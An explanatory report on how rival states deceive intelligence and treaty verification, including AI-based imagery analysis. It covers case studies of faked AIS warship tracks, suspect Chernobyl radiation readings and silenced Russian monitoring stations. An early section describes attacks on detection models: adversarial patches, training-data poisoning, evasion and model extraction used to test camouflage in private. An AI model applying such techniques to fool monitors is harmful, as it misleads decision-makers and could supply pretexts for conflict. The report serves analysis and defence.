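# How rival states can deceive AI-based intelligence and verification

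## How states monitor each other and where AI enters

States monitor each other's armed forces, weapons programmes and treaty compliance with photographic and radar satellites, ship-tracking signals, seismometers, radiation detectors and, increasingly, publicly available images online. These sources produce far more material than people can review. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to search drone video for vehicles and equipment, and the United States has since used AI for part of the reviewing. China and Israel have done the same. Most of this AI is computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images. A state that wants to deceive its rivals can now try to fool this software as well as the cameras and analysts.

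### Intelligence and verification

States monitor each other through intelligence and verification. Intelligence is what a state learns about a rival by its own means, without the rival's consent. In October 1962, for example, American photo interpreters found Soviet missiles in Cuba in pictures from a U-2 spy plane. Moscow had shipped the missiles in secret and had not agreed to any inspection. Verification means checking whether a party keeps an agreement, often with that party's consent and with agreed instruments. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, each member without nuclear weapons undertakes to accept inspections "for the exclusive purpose of verification of the fulfillment of its obligations" (quoted by Hiroshima for Peace).

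Those inspections work much like an audit. According to the safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the operator of a nuclear plant records every transfer of material and periodically counts what is there. The national authority reports the figures, and the agency's inspectors check them against their own measurements. For each period, the "material unaccounted for" is the opening stock plus what came in, minus what went out, minus the closing stock. It is rarely zero, because measurements are imprecise and material stays behind in pipes and filters, so accountants compare it with its estimated uncertainty. A gap well within that uncertainty is probably noise, but a gap several times larger than the uncertainty needs an explanation.

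The two forms of monitoring give a state that wants to cheat different opportunities. An inspected state knows where the instruments are and often houses them, so it has chances to tamper with them, but the inspectors get access and can check the figures it has declared. A state watched by foreign satellites may not know exactly what is observing it, but it has no obligation to help the state that operates them. In practice the two forms overlap. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own satellites for verification, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or use deliberate concealment to evade them.

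Transparency is the degree to which states can see each other's military or technical activity. States want it partly so that they can catch cheating while they still have time to respond. It also discourages cheating, because a state that expects to be caught has less reason to try. States also want to avoid arming against threats that do not exist. In the late 1950s, for example, many American officials feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and some forecasts for 1961 put the Soviet intercontinental force well above a hundred launchers. In September 1961 a new US estimate, which drew on the first satellite photographs, cut the figure to between 10 and 25.

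### From event to decision

An observation passes through about six steps before anyone acts on it, and a deceiver can interfere at each one. Suppose a state is trying to observe a truck-mounted missile launcher.

1. The event. Before dawn the truck leaves its shed. The deceiver can work on the scene itself: drive out between two satellite passes, throw netting over the truck, or park an inflatable copy in another valley.
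2. The sensor. A satellite photographs the area. A rival can dazzle it with a laser, jam it or spoof it, which means feeding a sensor or data network signals made to look genuine. Brett Markham (2026), in *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham*, told a House subcommittee that several nations are developing their own means to jam and spoof GPS, the signal from which ships and aircraft take their position. Markham is deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government.
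3. The data link. The image travels to the ground and into an archive. Someone with access could delay it, alter it or slip in another. Encryption makes that hard on a government's own network. A picture from social media has no such protection, unless it carries a provenance record, signed data that states where it came from and how it was changed.
4. The AI model. Software searches the image and either marks the truck or passes over it. An adversarial patch, a printed pattern on the truck's roof, might make the model miss it. Data poisoning, the planting of material in the model's training data, can change how the model behaves long before the truck moves.
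5. The human analyst. A person looks at what the model marked, compares it with other reports and writes an assessment. The deceiver can supply what the analyst already expects to find, or so many false marks that the analyst stops taking them seriously.
6. The decision. A leader acts, waits or goes public. In Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview from 2021, the political scientist Amy Zegart recalled that President Kennedy had thirteen days to deliberate over Cuba and said that a leader today might have thirteen minutes. A false report has to survive only that long.

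*An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025), by Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, divides the threats at the fourth step into four types. Poisoning corrupts the model during training, and evasion presents it with an input that it misreads. Data inference reveals what the model learned from, and model extraction yields a working copy of it. Neither corrupts anything by itself, but an attacker with a copy can test camouflage in private until it works. The paper, written for a conference on monitoring nuclear tests, lists possible attacks and gives no case of a state carrying one out.

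AI recognition can also happen in orbit, before a satellite sends its data to the ground. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO, 2026), which runs American spy satellites, has added more than 200 of them in recent years and expects the fleet to outgrow what human operators can manage. It is applying AI on the satellites themselves, which saves time and bandwidth. But if a satellite sends down only the images that its model has marked, nobody on the ground can review the rest later. The NRO's director, Chris Scolese, has said the office needs to look inside the "black box" and check that a model's outputs are correct.

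Most important judgments rest on more than one channel of evidence. A satellite, a seismometer and an intercepted phone call are independent channels if a deceiver would have to corrupt each one separately. Two models that search the same doctored photograph are not independent, because one forgery can mislead both.

### What a detection model does

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed the NGA until late 2025, compared computer vision to the airport camera that matches a traveller's face with a passport photograph, but said he wished his agency's task were that easy (The Cipher Brief, *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*). Detection is harder because a model has to search hundreds of square kilometres instead of comparing one well-lit face with one stored picture, and because the owners of the objects it is looking for, unlike the traveller, may want it to fail.

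To train the model, people go through thousands of images, draw a box around each launcher, truck or ship, and label it. The model is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. A program runs the images through it, compares the output with the human labels, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this until few errors remain. Nobody writes a rule for what a launcher looks like, so the finished model responds to whatever separated launchers from everything else in the training images, which may include shadows or tyre tracks.

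The NGA planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling at this scale, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The work also dates quickly. In *Sensing the Threat*, Shelby Pierson (2026) points out that models trained on a fixed set of images can soon become obsolete as adversaries modify their equipment and use deception. Secrecy rules often keep developers from seeing the images they would need for retraining. Pierson was the NGA's director for analysis and wrote the paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank.

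For each object it picks out, the model produces a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The score roughly measures how strongly the object resembles the training examples, but it is easy to misread as the chance that the label is right. An object unlike anything in training can still get a high score with the wrong label. Operators choose a threshold, and the system marks everything that scores above it and drops the rest.

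In an invented example, one image contains four objects. A launcher in the open scores 0.93 as "launcher", a launcher under netting 0.41, a fuel truck 0.58 and a stack of pipes 0.22.

| Threshold | Objects marked as launchers | Real launchers missed | Other objects wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Open launcher, netted launcher, fuel truck | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.5 | Open launcher, fuel truck | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
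| 0.6 | Open launcher | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

A missed detection is a forbidden or threatening activity that the monitor fails to report. A false alarm is a report of an activity that did not happen, and it may be accidental or deliberately caused by a rival. The third column gives the miss rate, the share of real cases that produce no report, and the fourth gives the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that produce one. No threshold gets all four objects right, because the fuel truck scores higher than the netted launcher. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better model or better pictures. Nuclear inspectors face the same choice without AI when they decide how large a gap in the accounts must be before they ask questions.

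A rival can deceive the system by hiding real objects or inventing false ones, and each method leads to one of these errors. Hiding a real object, as the netting does in the example, pushes its score below the threshold and causes a missed detection. Inventing pushes the score of something harmless, or of nothing at all, above the threshold and causes a false alarm. No threshold can separate a good dummy launcher from a real one, because both score equally high, so the analyst needs another kind of evidence, such as heat or radar. A patient rival can also use invented launchers to hide a real one. Enough of them will tempt the operators to raise the threshold or ignore the marks, and the real launcher can then drive out unnoticed.

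### How much the machines do

The NGA has published a good deal about its own practice. It took over the imagery side of Maven in January 2023. (A sister system, Maven Smart System, combines many kinds of data for military planners (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘unchained’*, 2025).) In May 2025 Whitworth reported 20,000 active users and millions of detections a day (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). By March 2026 Markham reported more than 30,000 users. Markham also said that automated tools, which look for changes between images and extract features, do about 30 percent of the agency's basic analytic work. Military commands had told the agency that Maven cut the time to detect an object of interest by up to 80 percent in some cases.

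Some products now leave the agency with no person involved. In Breaking Defense's June 2025 report *‘No human hands’*, Whitworth described a label reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), with a matrix showing whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the result. He wanted commanders and the president to know what they were looking at. He said a human may still need to check the model's work when it is used for targeting, warning and safety of navigation.

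Growth in data increases the pressure to automate. Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, who succeeded Whitworth as director of the NGA, expects the volume of data the agency takes in to more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (*Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, 2026). Bredenkamp wants the agency to be "AI first" but to keep people involved in the decisions that matter most. In May, Bredenkamp told an industry audience that AI "does not replace human judgment", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026).

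Pierson thinks American intelligence agencies have moved far too slowly. As of January 2026, Pierson writes, they still relied mostly on people to scan images, pick out objects and judge changes by hand. Pierson blames institutions more than technology, because analysts answer personally for their judgments and have little doctrine on what to do with a confidence score. According to open-source reporting that Pierson cites, China runs continuous automated tracking of ships and construction in the South China Sea. Israel uses computer vision as a first pass to direct analysts to new activity.

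These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If tools do 30 percent of the basic work, people still do the other 70 percent and nearly everything that is not basic. Both sides were also trying to persuade, since the NGA's leaders were asking Congress for money and Pierson is arguing for faster adoption. In 2026, AI seems to sort a large and growing share of American imagery, while people still make most of the judgments. It is much harder to tell how well the sorting works, because Markham's and Bredenkamp's testimonies include user counts and time savings but no miss rate or false-alarm rate, let alone rates against an opponent who is trying to cause errors. By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models under its new scheme for testing their reliability.

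Human review also catches false alarms more reliably than missed detections. In a podcast on Audioboom, Whitworth described the usual arrangement, in which an algorithm searches the imagery and cues a person to look at particular places. That person can reject a false alarm, but a missed detection is found only if someone searches images that the model passed over or hears of the activity through another channel. Pierson recommends making machine-first detection the default and manual scanning the exception. This would save a great deal of labour, but fewer people would search the images the model passed over, so a state that hid an activity from the model would be more likely to hide it from the agency too.

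A state with no monitor knows that it cannot see what its rival is doing, so it can keep forces in reserve or refuse an agreement it cannot check. A state with a monitor may give up those precautions. If its rival has learned to hide from the monitor, the state has false confidence, meaning that it trusts the monitor more than the monitor's reliability warrants. If the rival has learned to fake activity, the monitor can show an attack that never took place, and someone who wants a war can use that as a pretext, a false or exaggerated event offered as the reason for an attack. Monitoring that a rival can manipulate may be worse than none, depending on how often deception succeeds and how much the state overtrusts the monitor.

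## False warship positions in ship-tracking data, 2020–2021

Most large ships on international voyages must use the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's identity and position by radio so that others nearby can avoid it. These broadcasts also feed public maps and the software that companies, journalists and governments use to follow shipping. Between August 2020 and July 2021, invented voyages of real warships appeared in this data, including some into waters that Russia claims.

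### What a ship broadcasts

A position report is 168 bits long. Its main contents are an identification number called the Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI), latitude and longitude, speed, course, heading, and whether the ship is under way or at anchor (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, *SeaSpoofFinder*, 2026). The ship's satellite-navigation receiver, usually GPS, calculates the position. A transponder adds the identification number and sends the report.

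Nothing in an AIS message proves who sent it, so any transmitter can claim any vessel's identity, as *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) points out. A digital signature on each message would prove the sender's identity, as it can for other sensors, but AIS has none. Tracking sites and Wikipedia also publicly list the identity numbers (MMSIs) of many warships.

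Nearby ships, shore antennas and satellites receive the position a ship broadcasts by radio. Data companies pool and sell these reports, and sites such as MarineTraffic plot them on a map. Some pools also accept reports from volunteers over the internet, so a false position can appear on the map without anyone transmitting it by radio.

A ship can therefore appear in the wrong place because its GPS receiver has picked up false signals or because someone has added false positions to the tracking data. In the first case, an attacker broadcasts counterfeit GPS signals stronger than the real ones, so the receiver computes a wrong position and the ship's transponder transmits it. The crew may be fooled as well, and the reported positions of all ships in range tend to jump at once. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) describes how the *MSC Antonia*,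 a 75,000-ton container ship, ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after such interference and stayed there for more than five weeks.

A forger can make a ship appear in a false position on a tracking map by inserting a fake track into the data feed. The real ship need not be involved and may be in port with its transponder off. Sailors near the false position notice nothing because no signal reaches them.

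A crew can falsify its own ship's Automatic Identification System (AIS) reports, and an outsider can transmit reports by radio in another ship's name. Todd Humphreys, who works on satellite-navigation spoofing, said it was "easy to gin up a fake AIS signal" for a British destroyer, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *UK Warship victim of Russian Cyberattack* (2021).

### Bergman's search

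Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst for the monitoring groups Global Fishing Watch and SkyTruth, first came across tracks without ships in harmless data from simulated sailboat races. Whoever ran the races had generated realistic positions for each competitor and fed them into a public AIS site, as Bergman explains in Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*. Groups of sailboats appeared hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, yet the data showed them being received by shore antennas, which usually reach about 60 miles at most.

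The next clue came from the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, which reported that nine Swedish navy vessels had appeared on AIS on 4 and 5 February 2021 as if on manoeuvres south of Karlskrona. The navy confirmed that the positions were false. At first Bergman could not tell them from real ones. But AIS messages also carry data that transponders use to coordinate with each other, and in the full messages Bergman found a pattern specific to the false tracks. The article does not describe the pattern, presumably so that the forger could not correct it. Bergman then wrote an automated query to search Global Fishing Watch's worldwide database for it.

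The query returned nearly 100 naval vessels, almost all American or European, with suspect tracks between 27 August 2020 and 15 July 2021. Most of the tracks were in the Baltic or elsewhere in northern Europe. A matching pattern was only grounds for suspicion, so Bergman looked for satellite images of the reported positions taken at the reported times. The European Space Agency publishes suitable images from two sets of satellites. Sentinel-1 uses radar, which works through cloud, and it covers any place in Europe about every other day and reliably detects ships longer than 50 metres. Sentinel-2 takes optical images, less often but in more detail.

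For 15 vessels from seven countries, an image covered the place and time of a suspect track, and none of these images showed the ship. Bergman also checked the same vessels at times when their AIS looked normal, and each time there was a ship at the reported position.

One of the 15 was the *USNS Bruce C. Heezen*, a 100-metre American survey ship that AIS placed in the North Sea on 18 September 2020. The radar image for that moment shows two much smaller Norwegian trawlers and no survey ship. The false track ended in the Baltic on 23 September. Four days later the *Heezen* was broadcasting normally off Virginia, which it could not have reached from the Baltic in that time. Another false track showed the aircraft carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth* leading five British, Dutch and Belgian warships about 20 miles off Ireland on 17 September. The optical image shows none of the six, and photographs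 and news reports place them in port elsewhere.

Fifteen out of fifteen is a strong result for the query. If the timing of satellite passes picked those vessels more or less at random, the result implies with 95 percent confidence that at least four in five of the flagged vessels had false tracks. It is much weaker evidence of how many forgeries the query missed. The query could find only forgeries that shared the pattern of the Swedish ones, so it would miss a forger who worked differently or who learned the pattern and avoided it.

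### Defender and Evertsen

The British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate HNLMS *Evertsen* docked in Odesa, Ukraine, on 18 June 2021. That night MarineTraffic showed both ships leaving port and sailing to within two nautical miles of Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in occupied Crimea. Live webcams showed them in Odesa harbour the whole time. The ships were 180 miles from the false position, according to RNT Foundation's *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified* (2021), which reprints the start of the original USNI News report.

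USNI News traced the false positions to a receiving station in Chornomorsk, close to Odesa, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites*. That is suspicious in itself, because Sevastopol is far beyond the normal range of an antenna there, just as the mid-Atlantic was far beyond the range of the antennas that had supposedly picked up the yachts' signals.

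On 23 June *Defender* really did sail past Crimea, about 1.8 nautical miles inside the 12-mile zone that Russia claims there, on a normal transit course and with its AIS on. Russia said its forces had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, but Britain denied this. Bergman thinks the encounter could have gone worse if *Defender* had kept its AIS off, because a forger could then have shown it closer to shore or manoeuvring aggressively. Such a track could even serve as a pretext for an attack.

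About a week later, tracking sites again showed a false position, this time placing the American destroyer USS *Ross* five miles off Crimea at night with a Ukrainian patrol boat beside it. The track caused a stir among people who follow military movements online, until a webcam stream showed the destroyer in Odesa. The US Navy confirmed that the ship had been in port from 27 to 30 June.

Navies know where their own ships are, and the British defence ministry told the BBC that the faked carrier group had "no operational impact". But it added that manipulating AIS "could result in a serious incident" (BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier*). Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, said warships would never use AIS in times of tension and war. So the likely victims were people without a navy's other sources, such as reporters, online analysts and anyone whose software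 uses AIS data without checking it.

Harbour cameras quickly revealed the truth in Odesa, but there are none on the open sea. Bergman could not check a track that put the USS *Roosevelt* four nautical miles inside Russian waters near Kaliningrad on 26 November 2020, because it was too short to coincide with any satellite image. The best argument against it was that nobody had reported the row such a visit would have caused.

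### Who did it

Nobody has publicly established who made the tracks. Humphreys thought Russian disinformation was the most likely source, and defence sources quoted in the press suggested the same. The locations fit that suspicion, since suspect tracks put 11 warships of NATO countries and their allies in Russian waters near Kaliningrad and Murmansk or in the disputed waters around Crimea. In *HMS Defender*, Tom Bateman quotes Anders Puck Nielsen of the Royal Danish Defence College, who read the *Defender* track as a message to the crews that "we know what you're up to, and we're ready for you".

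The evidence does not identify the forger. Two of the nearly 100 vessels were Russian, and their tracks led into Ukrainian and Polish waters. A website for armchair sailors could use the same technique, so the technique is not evidence that a state was responsible. Bergman at first suspected a single compromised shore station, but then found that several had reported false positions. Some of these stations were close to the ships, and others were implausibly far from them. One in Gdynia, Poland, appeared to receive a signal from a vessel near Kiel, more than 300 miles away. Bergman's best guess was that the positions came from a simulator program like the one behind the yacht races, but Bergman did not know how the program's output got into the feeds.

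GPS spoofing now looks unlikely in the *Defender* case, though early commentators also blamed it. A false GPS signal in Odesa should have shifted the reported positions of other ships in the harbour too. The suspect naval tracks in Bergman's study also came only from shore stations, although satellites receive AIS signals as well.

### A real warship under another number

In June 2025, the Russian guided-missile corvette *Boikiy* did the reverse, broadcasting its real position under a false identity. It left Conakry in Guinea with its AIS off. A vessel using the identification number 400000000 then appeared briefly near the Canary Islands, and later at the mouth of the English Channel, where it met two tankers under British sanctions, the *Sierra* and the *Naxos*. Tracking sites labelled it with the names of other ships that had used that number.

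Christian Panton, an independent analyst, drew attention to it on social media, and BBC Verify journalists then identified the ship (BBC's *Russian naval ship 'disguised' itself while passing through English Channel*). Satellite images showed a ship about 100 metres long, which matched the *Boikiy* and ruled out the other known users of the number 400000000. A webcam at Denmark's Great Belt Bridge then filmed a warship passing under the bridge while the tracking data showed that number at the same place.

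"Disguised" may be a little strong, since crews sometimes use that generic number to make their presence known for safety without saying who they are. But Frederik Van Lokeren, a former Belgian naval officer, said that Russian warships normally switch AIS off when they want to hide, and called this "very, very uncommon". It did not fool the Royal Navy, whose destroyer HMS *Duncan* and patrol ship HMS *Mersey* reported on the corvette's movements through the Channel, according to Royal Navy (2025). *Duncan* had been one of the six ships in the invented flotilla off Ireland.

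### Interference since 2024 and the tools that flag it

Since then, most of the growth has been in false GPS signals rather than invented voyages. Interference with satellite navigation affected more than 10,000 ships in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first quarter, according to ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026). In an open letter in January 2026, the coastal states of the Baltic and the North Sea, and Iceland, asked the shipping world to address the disruption (UK government, *The growing risks to maritime safety*, 2026).

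Raymaker and colleagues looked for false positions in the tracks of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. Their software predicts each ship's position from its last speed and heading. It flags a report that is more than 5 kilometres off the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots or puts the ship on land. If it flags at least 70 percent of a ship's reports over half an hour, it records an episode and then looks for other ships whose reported positions jumped in the same area at the same time.

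They found 31 persistent zones. Thirteen match outside reports of spoofing, nine more show an unmistakable spoofing pattern, such as many ships circling the same point, and the evidence for the other nine is only suggestive. One zone was in the Red Sea, where ships' reported positions jumped to a false line of latitude in January 2025. The *MSC Antonia*'s reported position jumped to the same latitude, to the fifth decimal place, before the ship ran aground that May. Another zone was active in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 Iran war.

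As with the missile launchers earlier, the number of vessels flagged depends heavily on the threshold. At the peak in the Gulf of Mexico, the strict test flagged 13 vessels and a loose one flagged 1,196. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the software flagged at most 1 percent of vessels. SeaSpoofFinder, the tool that Winkel and colleagues built, has more trouble with false alarms. It flags an event only when the reported positions of at least two ships jump from the same area to nearly the same point. It regularly finds such jumps around Kaliningrad, St Petersburg and the Black Sea, but it also flags events around Amsterdam almost every day, and its makers think many of the Amsterdam events may be faults in the data.

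Both tools would probably miss the false positions Bergman found, because they apply fixed rules about how ships move, and an invented voyage at a normal speed along a sensible route breaks none of them. Both also discard anomalies that affect only one vessel. SeaSpoofFinder also drops identification numbers ending in six zeros, which are usually placeholders, so it would exclude the *Boikiy*.

Single ships matter, though, because smugglers falsify positions one ship at a time. Global Fishing Watch found strong evidence that four tankers broadcast positions off Bulgaria and Romania in early 2023 while they were near the Kerch Strait, 400 miles away. Raymaker and colleagues count between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that probably faked their own positions. Faking a position is safer for a tanker than ceasing to broadcast, because insurers and ports treat a missing signal as a warning sign.

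Abdul Razak and colleagues try to identify the transmitter instead of judging the ship's reported track. Small differences in the electronics give each transmitter's signal a slightly different shape. Software can learn these shapes and check whether a signal matches the identity its sender claims. The team tested this on 13 days of recordings from the Bosphorus, using 50 transmissions at a time. When one known ship posed as another, the software ranked the impostor as more suspicious than a genuine sender about 99 times in 100. For transmitters new to the software, the figure was about 96. The method needs the raw radio signal, so it could protect a shore station from a false broadcast but could not detect a false voyage typed straight into the data feed.

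## Radiation readings from Chernobyl and Russia's silent monitoring stations

The false warships of 2020 and 2021 appeared in a public signal that any transmitter can imitate. Two cases involving radiation detectors suggest that official instruments are only somewhat safer, even though a known sensor in a known place sends its readings to a known recipient. In February 2022, a public map of the land around Chernobyl, in Ukraine, showed radiation levels that nobody has been able to explain physically. In August 2019, several Russian stations that help monitor the ban on nuclear tests stopped sending data after a missile accident, as the radioactive cloud drifted across the country.

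### From the detectors to the map

When Russia invaded, Ukraine had 66 working radiation detectors in and around the Chernobyl Exclusion Zone, the contaminated land surrounding the reactor that exploded in 1986. Security researcher Ruben Santamarta traces the path of their readings in *What Really Happened in Chernobyl During the Beginning of the Russian Invasion?*, the web version of a paper presented at the Black Hat conference in 2023.

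Each detector is a battery-powered box that counts gamma rays and converts the count into a dose rate, in microsieverts per hour. The dose rate estimates how fast a person standing there would absorb radiation. The box stores an average every hour and sends it by radio to a base station in the town of Chernobyl. If the dose rate passes a preset control level, the box reports every two minutes instead.

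A server at the base station processed the readings and passed them to a public website run by Ecocentre, the state enterprise in charge of the network. Other sites copied the numbers from there. The map showed the last value received from each station until a new one arrived, with a red dot if that value was above the control level. Anyone who controlled the server could therefore control the published reading for every station.

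### The spikes and the soil explanation

Russian troops entered the zone on 24 February 2022 and held the power plant by 17:00. Ukraine's nuclear regulator recorded the loss of control over the zone's nuclear sites at 20:30. Ten minutes later, seven stations showed raised radiation, some more than 40 kilometres apart. By 10:50 the next morning, 42 stations had shown 63 spikes between them.

The highest reading was 93 microsieverts per hour, at a station on the plant's grounds that normally reads about 7.7. At that rate, a person would reach the usual yearly limit for the public in under 11 hours. A Finnish nuclear inspector told the journalist Kim Zetter that levels above 100 microsieverts per hour for more than 48 hours normally trigger an evacuation (*Radiation Spikes at Chernobyl*, 2023).

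Ukraine's parliament at first said that the occupation made it impossible to establish the cause, according to Militarnyi's *In the Chernobyl exclusion zone, which was previously occupied by Russian troops*. Within about an hour, the regulator said that heavy military vehicles had disturbed the topsoil and thrown contaminated dust into the air (Firstpost's *Ukraine nuclear agency says Chernobyl radiation levels rising*). The regulator sent the IAEA figures for only six stations, the highest being 9.46. The IAEA said the levels were low and posed no danger to the public, although the public map was showing values ten times higher. Santamarta found no good reason for the choice of those six stations. The figure for one of them, Yanov Station, never appeared on the public map.

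Wood, Beresford and colleagues (2023), in *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil*, tested the widely accepted soil explanation using assumptions that favoured it. They assumed that vehicles had lifted the top 3 centimetres of soil everywhere within 50 metres of a detector and that all of it stayed in the air for an hour, and they ignored the shielding that so much dust would provide. The calculated dose rate rose to only 2.2 times its normal level, or three times for a detector on a concrete base. The map had shown 576 times the normal level at Ladyzhychi, a place on a minor road where an army had little reason to go.

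Driving over contaminated ground adds little to the readings because most of the radioactive caesium already lies near the surface, where the detectors register it. Traffic can lift caesium into the air but doesn't create more of it. In April 2020 the worst forest fires in the zone's history put far more caesium into the air than traffic could, and the same detectors showed no abnormal rise. The timing also does not fit traffic as the cause, because a camera recorded a Russian convoy near the Kopachi station about 18 hours before that station's readings spiked.

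A leak from the plant would not explain the readings either. Radiation from a leak should be highest near the source and spread with the wind, but Wood and colleagues found high readings scattered across the zone, next to stations that showed nothing unusual. Any fallout should also have stayed on the ground, yet by the first days of March, 55 detectors were transmitting again and all showed their normal levels. A separate network on the plant's grounds never showed an increase.

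Ukraine's regulator eventually rejected its own soil theory. Between June and December 2022, it led an international team, with Norwegian funding, that measured radiation on the ground, including where detectors had reported spikes, and found no trace of new contamination. The team's paper, *Preliminary assessment of the radiological consequences of the hostile military occupation* (2023), called the theory "barely plausible", as Santamarta reports in *Ukraine's nuclear regulator confirms Chernobyl's post-invasion radiation spikes had an 'abnormal origin'*. The paper did not establish what had caused the readings.

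### The case for injected values

Santamarta thinks a program on the base station's server inserted false values and blocked the real ones. The argument is based on patterns in copies of the data that other websites had kept, since the originals are gone.

The 63 spikes have only 13 different timestamps, and 56 of the spikes share just seven of them. Ten stations spiked in the same minute, at 21:50 on 24 February, whereas dust or a drifting cloud would reach scattered stations at different times.

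What happened after each spike is just as odd. These are the readings that the map showed for one station, Pozharne Depo, whose control level was 4.8:

| Time | Microsieverts per hour |
|---|---|
| 24 February, 20:00 | 1.76 |
| 20:40 | 8.79 |
| 21:00 | 1.76 |
| 21:50 | 9.46 |
| 25 February, 10:50 | 32.3 |

A working detector should have switched to two-minute reports at 20:40 and again at 21:50, but the map received nothing for 13 hours after the second spike. Santamarta could compare this with real exposures because in November 2020 technicians had held a strong radiation source next to some of the detectors to check their accuracy. One detector reached 124 microsieverts per hour, more than any reading during the invasion, and kept sending a new value every few minutes.

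Power cuts cannot explain the silence, since the detectors run on batteries. The whole system did not fail at once either, as Yanov Station sent ordinary hourly readings until at least 01:00 on 25 February, while most of the stations that had spiked sent nothing more. At all 19 stations where the level rose more than once, each spike was higher than the one before. Someone could have kept red dots on the map and made the danger seem to grow by inserting a high value and then blocking the true ones.

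Wood and colleagues raise the less sinister possibility that military activity disrupted the base station's reception of the radio signals. They point out that a detector in the town of Slavutych, connected by cable, showed no change. Santamarta considers interference extremely unlikely. Each radio message has a fixed structure and a checksum, a number calculated from its contents and used to detect accidental errors. Random noise would have had to turn dozens of messages into other valid messages with believable values, and only for certain stations.

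That is a strong objection to random interference. It is weaker against an ordinary software fault on the server, which could also give many stations the same time. But a fault would have to produce the rising values and the selective silence as well, and nobody has proposed one that does. The two analyses also disagree about when the spikes began. Wood and colleagues put the first at 12:30 on 24 February, at Chapaievka, but Santamarta's table gives 23:30 for what looks like the same reading. If 12:30 is right, the spikes started before the plant fell, and the ten-minute gap after the regulator's loss of control means little. (They also count 39 stations where Santamarta counts 42, probably because Santamarta found three more in a second website's copy.)

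Santamarta calls the readings "plausibly fabricated", and the evidence supports that description but nothing stronger. It makes a real rise in radiation very hard to believe and suggests the numbers went wrong on the server, but nobody has found the program that would have changed them.

### What was lost, and who might have done it

Investigators could have answered part of the question from the detectors' memory. Each detector stores 12,800 readings, about 17 months' worth at one an hour, before it overwrites the oldest. The records from the invasion should therefore have survived until roughly August 2023, and the regulator's survey team was in the zone well before then. Santamarta knows of no attempt to read them. Normal values in memory would have proved that the detectors never measured the spikes. Investigators would still have needed the server to distinguish injection from disrupted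 reception, because the detectors work properly in both cases.

Ukrainian officials say the Russians took it. A deputy head of the agency that manages the zone told Zetter that soldiers had removed hard drives and left other computer parts scattered around the offices. Air filters at 14 of the stations, eight of which had reported spikes, could also have provided evidence. The filters catch radioactive dust, so a laboratory could have tested them for it. Workers normally collected them about once a week, but the occupation stopped that, and landmines made it dangerous afterwards.

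Both sides had access to the system at some point, and Zetter suggests a motive for each. Russia was claiming that Ukraine was building a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material, at Chernobyl, and high readings might have supported the claim. Ukraine might have wanted to alarm Western governments or keep Russian soldiers away from parts of the site. The missing drives are consistent with either explanation, since Russia could have taken them to hide its own tampering or to stop Ukraine's. Zetter presents these explanations as speculation. The Ukrainian agency said it would consider an investigation after the war, if warranted.

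### The stations that stopped sending

In the Russian case, nobody has alleged a false reading. On 8 August 2019, an explosion during a missile test near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation in a nearby city. American officials believed the weapon was the Burevestnik, a cruise missile with a nuclear engine. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, mentioned only "isotope power sources".

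The wind carried the radioactive particles towards monitoring stations that Russia operates for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). The organisation's worldwide network includes seismometers, which register the shock of an underground blast, and about 80 radionuclide stations, which analyse particles and gases in the air. Russia has seven radionuclide stations. Each host country runs its own stations and sends the data to Vienna, and all the treaty's signatories can obtain it from there.

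The Dubna and Kirov stations stopped transmitting on 10 August, and Bilibino and Zalesovo followed on the 13th, as Reuters reported that month. A simulation published by the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, showed the plume reaching Dubna and Kirov on 10 and 11 August and Zalesovo on the 13th. Probably five stations went silent, though most accounts mention four. Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, found that only two of the seven stations were sending data by 13 August. The fifth silent station seems to have been Peleduy, in Siberia, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists among those that later resumed.

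Russian officials first told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said instead that sending the data was voluntary and that the organisation's mandate did not cover weapons development. Both statements could be true, but a country with a broken data link has no need to argue that it was entitled to withhold the data. Russia also told the IAEA that an international convention on reporting nuclear accidents did not apply because the site was not peaceful.

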